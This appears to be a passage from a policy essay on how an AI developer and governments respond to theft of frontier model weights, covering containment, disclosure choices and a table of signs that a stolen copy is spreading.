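1. **Stop any transfer still under way.** Investigators often prefer to watch intruders for a while to find all their ways in. With weights, waiting could be a serious mistake, because most of a model is useless and a complete copy is permanent.
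2. **Find out what the thief has.** The developer should preserve its logs and establish which version is missing, whether the thief also took the software for running it, and whether the developer had already trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. An early version might need no further work to become a safeguard-free copy.
3. **Keep newer weights away from the affected systems.** A thief with a hidden way in could otherwise take the next model as well, which would extend the useful life of the theft.
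4. **Tell the government and other leading developers.** The thief may be using the same method against them. The law may not require this quickly. California's 2025 law requires a report only if the theft of weights leads to death or injury. The EU's code of practice, which is voluntary, allows five days for a serious breach that involves stolen weights.
5. **Estimate the useful life.** The developer can compare the stolen model with the best open-weight models on hard biology tests. If it is well ahead, DNA companies and health agencies need a private warning so that they can check orders and unusual outbreaks more closely.

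OpenAI's plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents include finding the cause, containing the damage and reporting to the authorities. These steps are useful, but the public summary of the plans does not mention tracking stolen model weights.

Deciding whether to announce the theft is harder. An announcement helps others prepare and may lead witnesses to come forward, but it also alerts every possible buyer that a copy exists. If a state seems to be keeping the model to itself, a developer should probably start with private warnings. If the thief is a criminal demanding a ransom, or files have already appeared online, the case for announcing it publicly is much stronger.

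### Signs that a copy is spreading

The developer and the government would then need to watch for evidence that the thief had lost control of the model:

| Sign | How to check it | Innocent or less serious explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posts part of the weights | Compare the numbers with the original | A hoax, if they don't match |
| An unknown model reacts to the developer's secret passphrase | Repeat the test with similar phrases | A model trained on answers that contained the phrase |
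| A criminal sells access to a frontier model that never refuses | Ask questions that only the stolen model answers well | A swindler with an open-weight model |
| A new open-weight model has skills previously found only in the stolen one | Compare its structure, mistakes and unusual knowledge | Independent progress or distillation |
| A company that was distilling the developer's models suddenly stops | Look for the same patterns in other accounts | Better-disguised accounts |
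| Unrelated hacking groups begin using the same new methods | Ask security companies when each group started | A shared supplier or a leaked exploit |

Matching weights are the only sign that would settle the question by itself. The other signs are more convincing together, for example if a company stops distilling and then releases a model with a skill the developer had never sold. Investigators should answer offers to sell the weights but, given the record of the uranium stings, avoid advertising for them.

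A lack of signs would be only mildly reassuring. If the full weights appear online, the developer should tell governments exactly what the model can do, so they know which biological and chemical supplies to watch. The watch can end once an equally capable model is free for anyone to download.
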